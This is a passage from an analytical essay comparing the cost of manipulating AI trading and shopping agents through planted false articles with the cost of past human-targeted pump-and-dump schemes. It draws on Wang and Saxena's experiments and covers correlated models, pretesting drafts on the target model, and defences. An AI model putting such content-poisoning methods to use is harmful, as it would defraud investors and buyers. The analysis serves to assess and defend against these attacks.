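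This makes a single decision easier to change than a price, but also worth much less. Suppose 50,000 agents, a third of Robinhood's total, considered a heavily traded stock. The $300 article would persuade 2,300 of them, at a cost of 13 cents per changed decision, and they would place about $3 million of orders. If $5 billion of the stock traded that day, those orders would be 0.06% of the day's trading and would hardly move the price.

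The orders would matter in a tiny stock, but few agents may be following it. If each of the 150,000 agents followed 20 stocks picked at random from 5,000, about 600 would follow any one company. But most owners probably prefer companies they have heard of. An obscure drug company might have only a handful of agents following it unless the promoter could first make agents look for it, perhaps by adding its ticker symbol to posts about popular stocks.

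### Agents that make the same mistake

The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show how much the result can vary when agents share a news feed or a model. The table shows the result for 1,000 agents with r = 0.1 and s = 0.46 under three assumptions.

| What the agents share | Possible results | Chance of at least 100 changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Usually 33 to 59 changed decisions | Practically zero |
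| The same feed | About 460 in one case in ten, otherwise none | 10% |
| The same feed, model and instructions | All 1,000 in about one case in 22, otherwise none | 4.6% |

The expected number of changed decisions is 46 in every case, so the cost per changed decision is always $6.50. But a promoter who needs 100 buyers to take a block of shares will almost never find them among independent agents. Agents that share a feed usually produce no buyers and occasionally produce far more than 100. Posts cost about a dollar each, so the promoter can afford to keep trying, but that won't help if the feed excludes the website.

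The agents on many of the early accounts probably differ a good deal, because owners connected their own through tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The agents inside Robinhood's app may be more alike. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, customers could choose GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of the year, which gives thousands of people a reason to pick the same cheap model. An earlier version, GPT-5.6 Luna, usually sold after reading the unsourced headline in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, but GPT-6 Luna may react differently.

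Shared schedules could also make agents act at the same time. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops that lets an agent repeat a task, such as checking the market every morning. If owners all chose the opening of trading, their agents would read the same news and place orders together. The simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* crashed far less often when its 400 agents traded on different schedules.

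Robinhood is also preparing to offer weekend trading, so customers who see a headline on a Saturday won't have to wait until Monday to act on it. Wang and Saxena think a crash like the one after the AP tweet would require thin trading and no time for people to step in, and both could occur on a weekend. But the service will start with a selected list of stocks, which may leave out the tiny companies that promoters prefer.

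The tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed that different models do not always make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena point out that developers of profitable agents keep them private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the agents in use have in common.

### The case that agents are cheaper to move

The spam and German bank data suggested that promoters paid roughly $10 to $40 for each additional human buyer. If an article costs $300 and s = 0.46, changing an agent's decision costs less than $40 once 163 agents consider the stock, and less than $10 once 652 do. If s = 0.09, the thresholds are about 830 and 3,300 agents. All four thresholds are small compared with 150,000 accounts.

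Agents also respond far more often than people. Frieder and Zittrain estimated 36 buyers per million emails. Even if recipients read only one email in a thousand, just 3.6% of readers would have bought. The lower of the two success rates for agents is more than twice that, and the higher is nearly 13 times that.

A promoter who knows which model most agents use can also test many drafts on it before publishing. Each of Wang and Saxena's trials on GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.0005, so 1,000 trials would cost 50 cents. The promoter can't see the owners' instructions or the other news the agents will read, so success in these tests won't carry over fully. Even so, the promoter would know more than Lidingo's writers, who couldn't privately test a draft on copies of an investor and could only guess whether it would move Galena's price.

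Finally, an agent can act at once, whereas a person might look for a second report, ask someone or wait until the next day. Wang and Saxena note that people hand their trading to an agent so that it can trade without waiting for them.

### The case that they are not

Wang and Saxena contrast the fixed cost of a post with the cost of a pump-and-dump scheme, which they say grows with the trading volume the manipulator has to generate. But successful promoters have mostly had other people generate the volume. A Seeking Alpha article cost the same whether ten people read it or 10,000, and a million emails cost $80 however many recipients bought the stock. Newsletter promoters were already spreading one payment over a large audience. The human audience is still much larger than the audience of agents, since Robinhood has about 29 million customers, nearly 200 for every agent account.

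People also invest more than agents might. The German buyers put an average of €6,449 into a scheme, about five times the $1,330 that an average agent account might spend. If a euro is counted as a dollar, a promoter paid 0.15 to 0.6 cents per dollar invested. A $300 article with s = 0.46 would match that rate only if about 800 to 3,200 agents considered the same stock. With the aggregator, it would take about 4,000 to 16,000 agents. Both ranges are above the 600 agents per stock in the random example.

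By default, the agents in Robinhood's app ask their owners to approve each trade, so the formula also has to include the share of purchases that owners approve. If owners reject half of the purchases that agents propose because of a false story, the cost per completed purchase doubles.

The similarity between agents also helps defenders. A broker or AI company that learns of a successful trick can change the model, the default instructions or the list of sources for all its customers at once. Cutting s from 0.46 to 0.09 would raise the cost fivefold, and removing a website from the list would make anything published there useless to a manipulator. Nobody can change how 29 million people make decisions all at once, and some of the German buyers joined four or more schemes.

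At present the case against looks stronger for tiny stocks, because the agents likely to consider the same stock are too few and have too little money. That could change quickly if accounts grow. If the average account reached $17,000 and agents still spent 80% of it, a promoter would need only about 80 to 320 agents to match the cost of human buyers at s = 0.46.

### Agents that shop or recommend

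A company that wants shopping agents to choose its product earns its normal profit on every extra sale, so even one changed decision is worth something. Unlike a stock promoter, it doesn't need to buy shares beforehand or sell them before the price falls. The article is profitable when the cost per changed decision is below the profit on a sale.

Suppose a company makes $20 on each item and pays $300 for an article. If r and s were the same as for trading agents, the company would break even once about 330 shopping agents had looked for that kind of product. If it paid for a $1.08 post instead, it would need only two agents. A software company that makes $1,000 on each contract would break even on the $300 article with seven agents.

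The company can also wait. A stock promoter needs buyers during the same few days or weeks, but a product article can bring in customers for as long as it stays online, so N includes every agent that shops during that time. A delay of several days before search tools find the article hardly matters. The company also doesn't need agents to act together, because one sale a day for 30 days is worth as much as 30 sales in one afternoon.

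When an agent only recommends products, a person still has to follow the advice. If one person in five does, each sale costs five times as much as each changed recommendation. The person may also compare prices or read reviews first.

Competition is likely to be tougher than in the stock examples. Rival sellers can publish articles too, and popular products already have thousands of pages about them. In Liu, Hong and colleagues' tests, AI search tools cited planted articles far less often on a subject that people had already written about. A buyer may also return a product that doesn't work, whereas a promoter who has sold a worthless share keeps the money unless a court intervenes.

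The success rate is the weakest part of this extension, because the 46% and 9% describe decisions about stocks. Wang and Saxena expect agents in other fields to be vulnerable too, but they found that false news worked best when it imitated events that move share prices, and they argue that each field would need its own kind of false content. They also cite a study in which pricing agents changed their prices when researchers altered the format of the numbers, the order of the competitors or the accompanying commentary, but not the numbers themselves. A seller might therefore influence a shopping agent without making any false claim about the product.
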